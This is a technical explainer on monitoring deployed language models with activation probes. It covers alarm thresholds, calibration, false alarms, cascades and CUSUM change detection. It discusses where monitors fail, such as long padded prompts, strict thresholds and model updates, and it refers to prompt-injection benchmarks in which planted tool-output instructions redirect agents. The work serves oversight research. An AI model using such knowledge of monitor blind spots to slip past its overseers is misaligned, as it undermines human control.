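# Detecting shifts in a deployed AI model's internal states: alarm thresholds, false alarms and detection delay

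## What an activation monitor measures and what an alarm decides

An activation monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal state while the model serves users and turns it into a score for some property, such as harmful intent. Developers run such monitors alongside or instead of a second language model that reads the conversation as text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that helped Google DeepMind deploy activation monitors against misuse in its public Gemini products.

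A monitor needs a rule for turning scores into alarms. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single score is high enough. Other rules track the sequence of scores and raise an alarm when it stops looking normal. These come from change-point detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of factory inspection in the 1950s. Research on activation monitors deals mostly with single scores, while research on change detection deals mostly with data other than activations, so raising alarms on a stream of activation scores requires combining the two.

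### From activations to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, usually thousands, that represents the token in its context. This list is the token's activation at that layer. An exchange is one user prompt and the model's response. A 500-token exchange produces 500 activations at each layer.

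A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind, the linear probe, holds one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the products and averages the result over the tokens:

score = σ( b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n )

Here xⱼ is the activation of token j, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and n is the number of tokens. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A developer runs labelled examples through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

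Averaging can miss a few harmful lines in a very long document because they hardly move the mean. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Some of their replacements use the highest-scoring token or short window instead of the mean over the whole text.

For example, suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1.6. An exchange of two tokens has activations (1, 1) and (1.5, 0). The weighted sums are 1 and 3, their average is 2, and adding b gives 0.4. The score is σ(0.4), or about 0.60.

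A score of 0.60 sets off an alarm if it is at or above the threshold, the score at which the developer has decided to act. Suppose a test set contains four harmful exchanges, including this one, with scores of 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, and five harmless exchanges with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that score at or above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that do.

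| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Each row is a possible operating point, and a deployed monitor uses only one. Researchers more often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The test set above has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange, and the harmful exchange scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85 in all three rows.

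Because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, it is convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to running one. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless exchanges a day gets 10,000 daily false alarms. Only the highest harmless scores therefore matter to such a service, but AUROC averages over every pair of harmful and harmless scores. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested one monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

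### A harmful exchange and a changed stream

Everything so far has been about whether a single exchange is harmful. A developer may also want to know whether the stream of exchanges has changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, since a stream can change without containing any harmful exchanges.

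In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling its model Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its insights in real data. That request looks harmless, and a probe for harmful intent should give it a low score. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch honest data analysts. The evidence was the volume and repetition of the prompts, since variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on a tool that analyses conversations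 in aggregate, describes an earlier case of this pattern, in which automated spam generation was spread over multiple accounts.

Anthropic credits traffic classifiers, behavioural fingerprints, network addresses and request metadata for its findings, and does not mention activation probes. A harm probe might have detected nothing, even in aggregate, because monitoring a score can only reveal changes that affect that score, and many data-analysis prompts would not necessarily shift the average harm score.

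When the score does pick up a shift, averaging many scores can quickly reveal even a small one. Suppose a probe's scores in normal traffic average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the alarm threshold is 0.90. One morning, the average over a thousand exchanges is 0.13, and no score comes near the threshold. If the scores are independent, the average of a thousand has a standard error of 0.10/√1000, or about 0.003, so the morning's average is more than nine standard errors above normal. Real exchanges are not independent (one user may send fifty in a row), so the true figure is smaller, but a gap that large would still be clear after a substantial correction. Individual scores can also warrant alarms when there is no shift. A large service may receive ten plainly harmful requests every day for years, and each deserves an alarm even though the stream has not changed.

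To detect a change in a stream of scores, a developer needs a baseline, the distribution of scores in a period taken as normal. Xie writes the scores as Z₁, Z₂, … and assumes that they follow one distribution, F₀, up to an unknown moment and another, F₁, after it. A detection statistic W combines all the scores so far into one number, and the alarm sounds at the first time t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) exceeds a limit b. The classic choice of W is the CUSUM, a running sum of evidence for a change that is reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The limit b acts as the threshold, but false alarms are measured differently. A rule that runs indefinitely will usually raise a false alarm eventually even if nothing changes, so designers use the average run length, the expected number of observations before that happens.

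### What can change

A stream of activation scores depends on more than the people typing. Five things can move it.

- The users. New customers arrive, old ones leave, and banned accounts come back under other names. In the distillation campaigns, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests.
- Their requests. The same people may start asking for other things, or for the same things at greater length. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model.
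- The model. Activations belong to one particular set of weights, and an update replaces those weights. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, often leaves an old probe out of line with a signal that is still there.
- The monitor. A developer may retrain the probe or swap its architecture. Kramár and colleagues saw high variance between probes that differed only in their random starting weights, so retraining on identical data can move the scores of identical exchanges.
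- The serving system, meaning all the software between the user and the weights.

Changes to the serving system are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as changes to the model. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied only the batch size (the number of requests processed together) and the arithmetic precision on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When probes read identical prompts, 0.076% of their verdicts flipped. But the rounding errors also changed the text that the models generated. In one common number format, changing the batch size caused a quarter of the runs to diverge by the twentieth token, and 12.9% of verdicts flipped where the generated tokens had diverged. The flips went about equally in both directions and hardly affected AUROC, so they should barely change a stream average.

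Changes to the product around the model cause larger disturbances. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool in spring 2026 to three causes: a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from idle sessions, and a new instruction to be brief. The underlying interface to the model was unaffected. Each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different date, so together they looked like one vague decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic used complaints and test suites rather than probes, but a probe on the affected sessions would have received different inputs from the day of each change.

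### Whether to read internals at all

Some of the five causes affect an activation monitor more than a monitor that reads text, and Xie proposes starting from the text. The basic record in Xie's proposal is the observable interaction, which consists of the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback from users or tools. Scores, guarantees and alarms all build on that record, and internal representations are only "optional refinements". Xie's reasons are that internals are specific to one model and that whoever does the monitoring may not have access to them. Lack of access is a real problem for an outside auditor but hardly one for a developer who runs the model, while model-specificity is a problem for both. Xie's article is an invited discussion piece with no experiments testing either point.

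Gao gives a more general argument. Let O be everything in the observable record at the moment of monitoring, A the activations, and Y the outcome that the monitor should predict. A frozen, deterministic model computes A from O by a fixed function, A = f(O). Once O is known, A therefore adds no information about Y, which is written I(Y; A | O) = 0 in information theory. Any decision rule h that acts on activations can also be written as a rule that acts on the record, h(f(O)), so the best rule on the record does at least as well as the best rule on activations. Gao calls this an information ceiling.

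The proof is sound, but it allows the reader of the record unlimited examples and computing power. Such a reader could run the monitored model on the text and inspect the activations, so the proof does not show that any actual text classifier matches any actual probe. It also requires O to be complete. If a text monitor sees the user's message but not the developer's hidden instructions or a document that the model retrieved, the activations may carry information that the monitor's record lacks. Transcripts also omit the batch size, which can affect rounding, though Khatri's figures suggest that this matters little for a fixed prompt.

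*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a monitor gains from reading a model's state from the original run. The monitors had to detect whether a user's hint had changed a model's moral judgement, or whether an instruction planted in a tool's output had changed its decision to accept a piece of code. Some monitors read the original state. Others read the state that the same model produced when it processed a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript, or the transcript with an extra instruction in front. Monitors with the original state did best in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the strongest alternative. Their advantage was notably larger on exchanges where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour. The results show that anyone who has the transcript and the model can later recover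 most of what a probe uses. They don't show whether monitoring activations works better than monitoring text, because all the monitors read activations.

The usual argument for probes is that they add little computation, because the model has already computed its activations to answer the user. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier of comparable accuracy. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of six orders of magnitude against medium-sized text monitors. A developer can therefore score every exchange, which matters for monitoring a stream.

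The saving may come with some loss of accuracy. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared both kinds of monitor on the same responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. Four probes reached AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982, and two text monitors reached 0.995 and 0.996. At thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives, one of the probes and a text monitor fine-tuned for the task each detected 92.8% of harmful responses, but the probe flagged 6.8% of the safe ones and the text monitor 0.2%. The same probe did better than the fine-tuned text monitor when they had to judge responses as they unfolded. It caught 91.3% of harmful responses with false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones, against 57.5% and 16.3% for the text monitor. A second text monitor, built for such streaming use, caught 94.8% with false alarms on 5.8%.

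Developers can also combine a probe with a language model. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide. *Activation Monitoring* (Patel and Wang, 2024) had earlier found that its probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, which suggests why combining the two methods might help.

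Probes are also said to need fewer labelled examples than text classifiers, but the evidence for this is thinner. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that 80 synthetic examples brought probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies within a few hundredths of their best AUROC, while probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed several times as many. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples, and got better results on average when they added hundreds or thousands of negative ones. Neither study trained a text classifier on the same examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*,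 found that probes with enough training data beat asking a model for its verdict, but that model answered without any training examples, so the result does not compare probes with a trained text classifier. Gao mentions that probes may need less data, but adds that only a learning curve or a comparison with matched resources could establish this. Guan and colleagues drew the training examples for their probes and their fine-tuned text monitor from the same dataset, and the text monitor did better on complete responses, but they did not vary the amount of monitor training data, so their result does not show which would do better with few examples.

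Low cost is a good reason to use probes despite Gao's ceiling. The ceiling describes a reader with unlimited means, and a developer with a fixed budget may well get more from a cheap probe on all traffic than from an expensive classifier on a sample of it. But low cost doesn't show that activations reveal anything about the outcome that a complete record leaves out, and it doesn't answer Xie's point about model-specificity. After an update, a text monitor's input is still in the same language, so a shift in its scores reflects a change in what users or the model wrote. A probe's scores may shift because the new weights encode the same content differently, so its owner has to check the probe and collect a new baseline before the scores can be interpreted again.

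## Setting the threshold for a single task or conversation

Developers usually choose a threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit, such as 5% of harmless tasks. To apply that limit, they first have to decide what counts as one false alarm.

### What counts as one false alarm

The alarm unit is the span of activity on which a developer counts one false alarm, which may be a token, an exchange, a whole task or a day of traffic. The choice matters because a monitor can often raise an alarm at several points in the same unit. An agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) may need dozens of model calls to finish one task. If a probe scores every call and any high score interrupts the task, the user cares about how many tasks the monitor interrupts, not how many calls it flags.

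Suppose that each call in a harmless task sets off the alarm with probability p, and that the task has n calls. If the calls are independent, all n stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false positives are independent across calls, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per call would interrupt 22.6% of harmless five-call tasks, 40.1% of ten-call tasks and 64.2% of twenty-call tasks.

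Calls within one task are rarely independent, since they share a user, a topic and often a document. Gao gives limits that hold however the calls are related: the rate per task is at least p and at most np (or 100%, if np is larger). The rate is lowest when all the calls in a task raise alarms together, and highest when no two ever do. For ten calls at 5%, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and measuring the rate per call more precisely doesn't narrow the range. The developer has to measure whole tasks instead. One way is to give each task the highest score among its calls and set the threshold using those scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) treat a model's output the same way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, flagging the whole sequence if any step crosses the threshold and counting at most one false alarm per sequence.

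Each token in an exchange can also give a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on harmless coding requests padded with entire code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that used the highest value of a running average raised false alarms on 1.0% of short harmless prompts and 13.6% of these long ones. For a probe that relied on its highest-scoring tokens, the rate rose from 1.1% to 82.1%. The padding changed the content as well as the length, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole increase, but a maximum over more tokens would be expected to rise. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens raised false alarms on only 0.5% of the long prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

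### From a budget to a threshold

Once the developer has chosen the unit, they score a calibration set of harmless units that were not used to train the probe. Putting the threshold where 5% of the calibration scores lie above it doesn't reliably keep the true false positive rate within 5%, because the set can by chance contain too few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true rate within 5%.

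Tong and colleagues solve this by choosing a threshold from the ranked calibration scores. Let α be the budget and q the score that a share α of all harmless units exceed. Nobody knows q, but any threshold at or above it keeps to the budget. Suppose the developer uses the highest of m calibration scores as the threshold and raises an alarm only above it. This fails only if all m scores fall below q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the units are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep the risk of failure at or below δ, the developer needs

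(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the formula gives 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 harmless units. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest score in the set doesn't give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within budget. For small budgets, the minimum at this confidence level is roughly 3/α.

| False alarm budget | Minimum harmless units, 95% confidence | Minimum harmless units, budget kept on average |
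|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

The last column follows from conformal risk control, a weaker guarantee that Schirmer and colleagues also use. It keeps the false positive rate within budget on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But a developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may exceed the budget. With 19 harmless units and the highest score as the threshold, the average false positive rate is 5%, but there is a 38% chance that the actual rate is above 5%.

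A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest score, it breaks the budget only when fewer than r of the m scores exceed q. The probability of that is

Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. The developer picks the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ. With 100 harmless units and a 5% budget, the answer is the second-highest score, which carries a 3.7% risk of breaking the budget. The obvious method would leave five of the 100 scores above the threshold and carry a 62% risk.

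The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and tied scores only make it more cautious. It assumes that the calibration units are independent and come from the same distribution as the units the monitor will score after deployment, so fifty exchanges from one user don't count as fifty units. The guarantee covers only the overall false-alarm rate, and one group of users may get far more false alarms than another. It also no longer holds if the scores change for reasons other than the shift the monitor is meant to detect, such as an update to the model.

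Schirmer and colleagues tested both guarantees on mathematical reasoning and on harmful conversations, using scores from separate verifier models rather than activations. Their single-threshold monitors met the false alarm targets throughout. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. Methods that accumulate evidence over the steps flagged them later but caught more. The detection rate depended heavily on the score. The monitors detected nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset, where the researchers used a verifier trained to spot harm token by token, and fewer than 80% in another, where they used a general safety classifier.

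Some developers decide how much each kind of error matters instead of setting a budget. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The weights reflect how much worse it is to disturb ordinary users than to question a security researcher. However, this method doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate.

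### Gao's four experiments

Gao applied the ranking method to four prediction tasks, with 95% confidence and budgets of 5% and 10%. Each experiment compared a monitor that used activations, one that used the visible text, and a joint monitor that used both. For every task, Gao decided before examining the operating points that a monitor should detect at least 80% of the positive units at both budgets.

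- High-stakes requests: the monitor judges whether an input describes a situation with serious consequences, on data from McKenzie and colleagues. The alarm unit is one input.
- Refusals: the monitor predicts whether a model with 3 billion parameters will refuse a request, before the model has produced any of its response. The unit is one request.
- Planted instructions: AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, hides an attacker's instruction in the output of a tool. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after the agent has received that output and predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction. The unit is one case, which the agent attempts ten times.
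- Failed web tasks: in ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail. The unit is one task template.

The table gives the results for the activation monitors. "Harmless" here means the event in question, such as a refusal, did not happen. For planted instructions, Gao tested two probes, one that reads the last token of the agent's input and one that averages over the whole input.

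| Task | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms, detected | 10% budget: false alarms, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| Planted instructions (last token) | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Planted instructions (average) | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10.5% |
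| Failed web tasks | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors met the 80% standard at both budgets, but the reasons differ. On the failed web tasks, Gao had 23 harmless templates for calibration, but even a 10% budget requires 29. The method therefore gave no threshold, so the monitor could not raise an alarm and a dashboard would have shown a false positive rate of zero.

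The high-stakes monitor had just enough calibration data to set a threshold. With 69 harmless inputs, the only threshold permitted under a 5% false-alarm budget was the highest score among them. As a result, the monitor used only a fifth of its budget. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration data, but the scores of refused and answered requests overlapped too much. Even a 5% threshold without the 95% guarantee would have caught only 74.8% of refusals. Gao then retrained the monitor specifically to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it detected more refusals (81.1%) with fewer false alarms (6.7%). Choosing between the two versions by AUROC would therefore have meant picking the worse one for that budget. This test was exploratory and used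 data that Gao had already examined. A similar attempt for the 5% budget cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

In the AgentDojo results, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold applies to whole cases of up to ten attempts each. To keep the false alarm rate within 5%, the threshold had to be above the highest harmless score in nearly every calibration case. None of the attempts that carried out the planted instruction in the 38 positive cases scored that high.

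At the 10% budget, the monitors also raised far too many false alarms on AgentDojo. The last-token probe raised them in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors each did so in 15 of 75 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The most likely explanation is that the two sets differed. Gao built them from different user tasks, which imitates deployment fairly well, since users bring tasks that the developer did not collect. False positive rates also varied by kind of task. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where both of its false alarms occurred.

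With samples this small, zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with an actual detection rate of up to about 9%, and 14 false alarms in 75 cases is compatible with an actual false positive rate between 11% and 29%. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support. When Gao recalibrated the monitors using only one of the ten attempts for each case, the joint monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 95.7%, depending on which attempt was used. Much of that spread may be noise, since a single attempt per case leaves few positive cases, but it makes the ten-attempt results weak evidence of how the monitors would perform on an agent that tries each task once.

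Both agent experiments used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, so they do not show that activation monitors fail in general. On the other two tasks, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. However, the text monitor for high-stakes requests relied on simple word features, so activations might have added less to a stronger one.

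### Detection at strict thresholds

Other studies have found that a detector with a good AUROC can perform poorly at a strict threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors of planted instructions separated attacks from harmless prompts well overall but performed poorly when the permitted false positive rate was low. Detectors with similar overall scores could differ substantially at low false positive rates.

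McKenzie and colleagues trained activation probes on synthetic examples of high-stakes and low-stakes requests and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests for help with mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor, a prompted model with 70 billion parameters, detected 55% at the same rate. The probes caught considerably more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%.

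Many services could use a second model to examine a fifth of their harmless requests more closely, but few could refuse that many. In their summary, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as initial filters rather than standalone monitors. They also found that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97. They don't report how these examples affected detection at a 1% false positive rate, and Gao's refusal experiment suggests that detection at that rate may not improve as much as AUROC does.

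### Calibrating a cascade

A cascade is a monitor with two or more stages, in which a classifier that needs little computation scores everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Each stage can have its own threshold and its own budget. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computation, while one at the last stage may prevent a user from getting an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that produces a score at every token, so that the system can stop a response partway through. Scoring every token creates the compounding problem again, because one stray high score could flag a harmless exchange. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe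 on scores averaged over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that only sustained evidence produces a high value. In service, they replace the window with an exponential moving average:

new average = a × new score + (1 − a) × old average

where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The effect is similar, but the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

During development, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat is large enough to supply the 2,995 or more independent harmless units needed to certify a 0.1% budget, but its conversations may not resemble the traffic of another company's model. Three earlier versions of the system, which used thresholds set on WildChat, refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real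 traffic. The mismatch led to fewer refusals than planned, the opposite of what happened on AgentDojo. Fewer refusals are good for users, but a higher threshold than necessary also lets more harmful exchanges through.

The first stage needs a different kind of calibration, because the second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but never receives the harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. In an earlier cascade without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic would go to the second stage.

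In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then rests on a weighted sum of both scores, taken before the function σ squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of all queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe had passed to the next stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, and lower if any flags were correct.

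Cascades also differ in how they select cases for the second stage. Kramár and colleagues forward the cases that score between two thresholds, where their probe is uncertain, while McKenzie and colleagues forward the cases that score closest to the median. The median rule works on McKenzie and colleagues' test sets because half of the cases are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the two groups. In real traffic, where harmful exchanges are rare, the median exchange is plainly harmless, so the same rule would mostly forward cases that don't need the second stage.

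### How many flags, and how many of them true

Even a flag rate of 0.05% produces many flags on a popular service. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025 at over 2.5 billion messages a day. If a service had 2.5 billion exchanges a day and the same rates as Anthropic's shadow deployment, it would send 137.5 million exchanges a day to the second classifier and flag 1.25 million.

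How many of those flags are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are truly harmful:

share of flags that are true = base rate × detection rate / flag rate

The base rate of harmful exchanges and the monitor's detection rate on real traffic are unknown, so the table shows results for three possible base rates and an assumed detection rate of 80%.

| Base rate | Harmful exchanges per day | Detected per day | Share of 1.25 million flags that are true |
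|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 0.16% |

Catching more of the harmful exchanges would hardly change this. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, 98% of the monitor's flags would still be false even if it caught every harmful exchange. Balanced test sets hide the problem. The probe that detected 43% of positive cases at a 1% false positive rate is right in 98% of its alarms when half of the cases are positive, but it would be right in only about 4% if one exchange in 1,000 were positive.

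For half of the flags to be true at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and 80% detection, the developer would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.0008%. Certifying such a threshold takes about 375,000 independent harmless exchanges, by the formula for the minimum calibration size. A large service has that many, but someone would have to check that they are harmless. Even a few harmful exchanges left in the calibration set could rank highest and raise the threshold.

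Whether a low share of true flags is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag ends one response, a harmless user loses one answer in 2,000 and can rephrase the question. If a human analyst spends two minutes on each flag, 1.25 million flags a day would occupy more than 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If a single flag suspends an account, the alarm unit becomes the account instead of the exchange. Assuming independent exchanges and a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who has 20 exchanges a day would then have a 26% chance of suspension within a month. A rule for suspending accounts therefore needs its own threshold, calibrated on whole accounts.

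## Average time to a false alarm and delay in detecting a change

Developers who run an alarm rule on a whole stream care about how long the rule runs before a false alarm and how many exchanges pass between a real change and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both. Statisticians worked out this trade-off for streams of numbers in general, so it holds for a probe's scores only as far as those scores meet the statistical results' assumptions.

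### How long until a false alarm

Let T be the number of exchanges that have passed when a rule raises its alarm. The average run length is the expected value of T when nothing ever changes. On a service with a million exchanges a day, an average run length of one million means about one false alarm a day, if the rule restarts after each alarm.

The average run length alone doesn't determine how likely an early false alarm is. A rule that raised a false alarm on the first exchange half the time, and otherwise on exchange 1,999,999, would have an average run length of one million. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) explains that for the usual rules, with independent observations and a long average run length, the time to a false alarm is close to exponential, so its average determines the whole distribution. With an average run length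 of one million, the chance of a false alarm is then about 63% in the next million exchanges and 1% in the next 10,000. When observations are dependent, the distribution may not be close to exponential. The paper suggests limiting the chance of a false alarm in any window of a fixed length instead, which is generally a stricter requirement.

The average run length also doesn't show how likely an alarm is to be true. Suppose real changes come at random, once in ten million exchanges on average, and the average run length is one million. False alarms are then ten times as frequent as changes, so there is a 91% chance that the first alarm comes before the change. This chance is called the probability of false alarm. It is more useful than the average run length, but calculating it requires a probability distribution for the time of the change, which developers rarely have.

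### How long until a real change sets off the alarm

The detection delay depends on when the change comes and on the scores that came before it. No rule has the shortest expected delay for every possible change-point, so theorists usually compare rules by their worst case. Gary Lorden proposed one such measure in 1971 and Moshe Pollak another in 1985:

Lorden's delay = the largest value, over all ν and all X₁, …, Xν, of E[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, Xν]

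Pollak's delay = the largest value, over all ν, of E[T − ν | T > ν]

Here ν is the number of exchanges before the change, X₁, …, Xν are their scores, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. Lorden's measure uses the scores before the change that make the expected delay longest, however improbable they are. Pollak's measure averages over all histories in which the rule has not yet raised an alarm, so it is never larger than Lorden's.

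*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) derives both Lorden's and Pollak's measures of delay from assumptions about how the time of the change arises. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the result in terms of an adversary who picks the time of the change to make the delay as long as possible. An adversary who sees all the data can force the delay given by Lorden's measure, while one who knows only the rule's average performance can force the delay given by Pollak's. People who misuse a hosted model normally can't see the monitor's scores, so Pollak's measure is more realistic for them, though they may learn something from which of their requests fail.

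Neither measure accounts for how long the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that both can be unsuitable when an alarm is useless once the change has ended. Both also give every exchange of delay equal weight, although each further exchange may do more harm than the last. And they cover only the first alarm, although a monitor on a public service will probably raise many false alarms, and keep running after them, before a real change occurs.

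### From a likelihood ratio to CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM rule in 1954. Suppose that scores have probability density f₀ before the change and f₁ after it, and that the developer knows both. The evidence for a change in a single score x is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), is positive if x is more likely after the change than before, and negative if it is less likely. Its average is negative before the change and positive after. The average after the change is the information rate, I, which statisticians also call the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

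If the developer suspected that a change had come right after exchange k, they could add up the evidence from exchange k + 1 onwards. Adding is correct for independent scores because their probabilities multiply. Since the developer doesn't know k, CUSUM uses whichever k gives the largest total:

Wₙ = max over k from 0 to n of [ ℓ(Xₖ₊₁) + … + ℓ(Xₙ) ]

With k = n there is nothing to add and the total is zero, so Wₙ is never negative. The next score adds the same amount to every other total, so the largest remains the largest unless it falls below zero. The formula therefore reduces to

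Wₙ₊₁ = max( 0, Wₙ + ℓ(Xₙ₊₁) )

and the system has to store only one number. The alarm sounds when W reaches a limit b.

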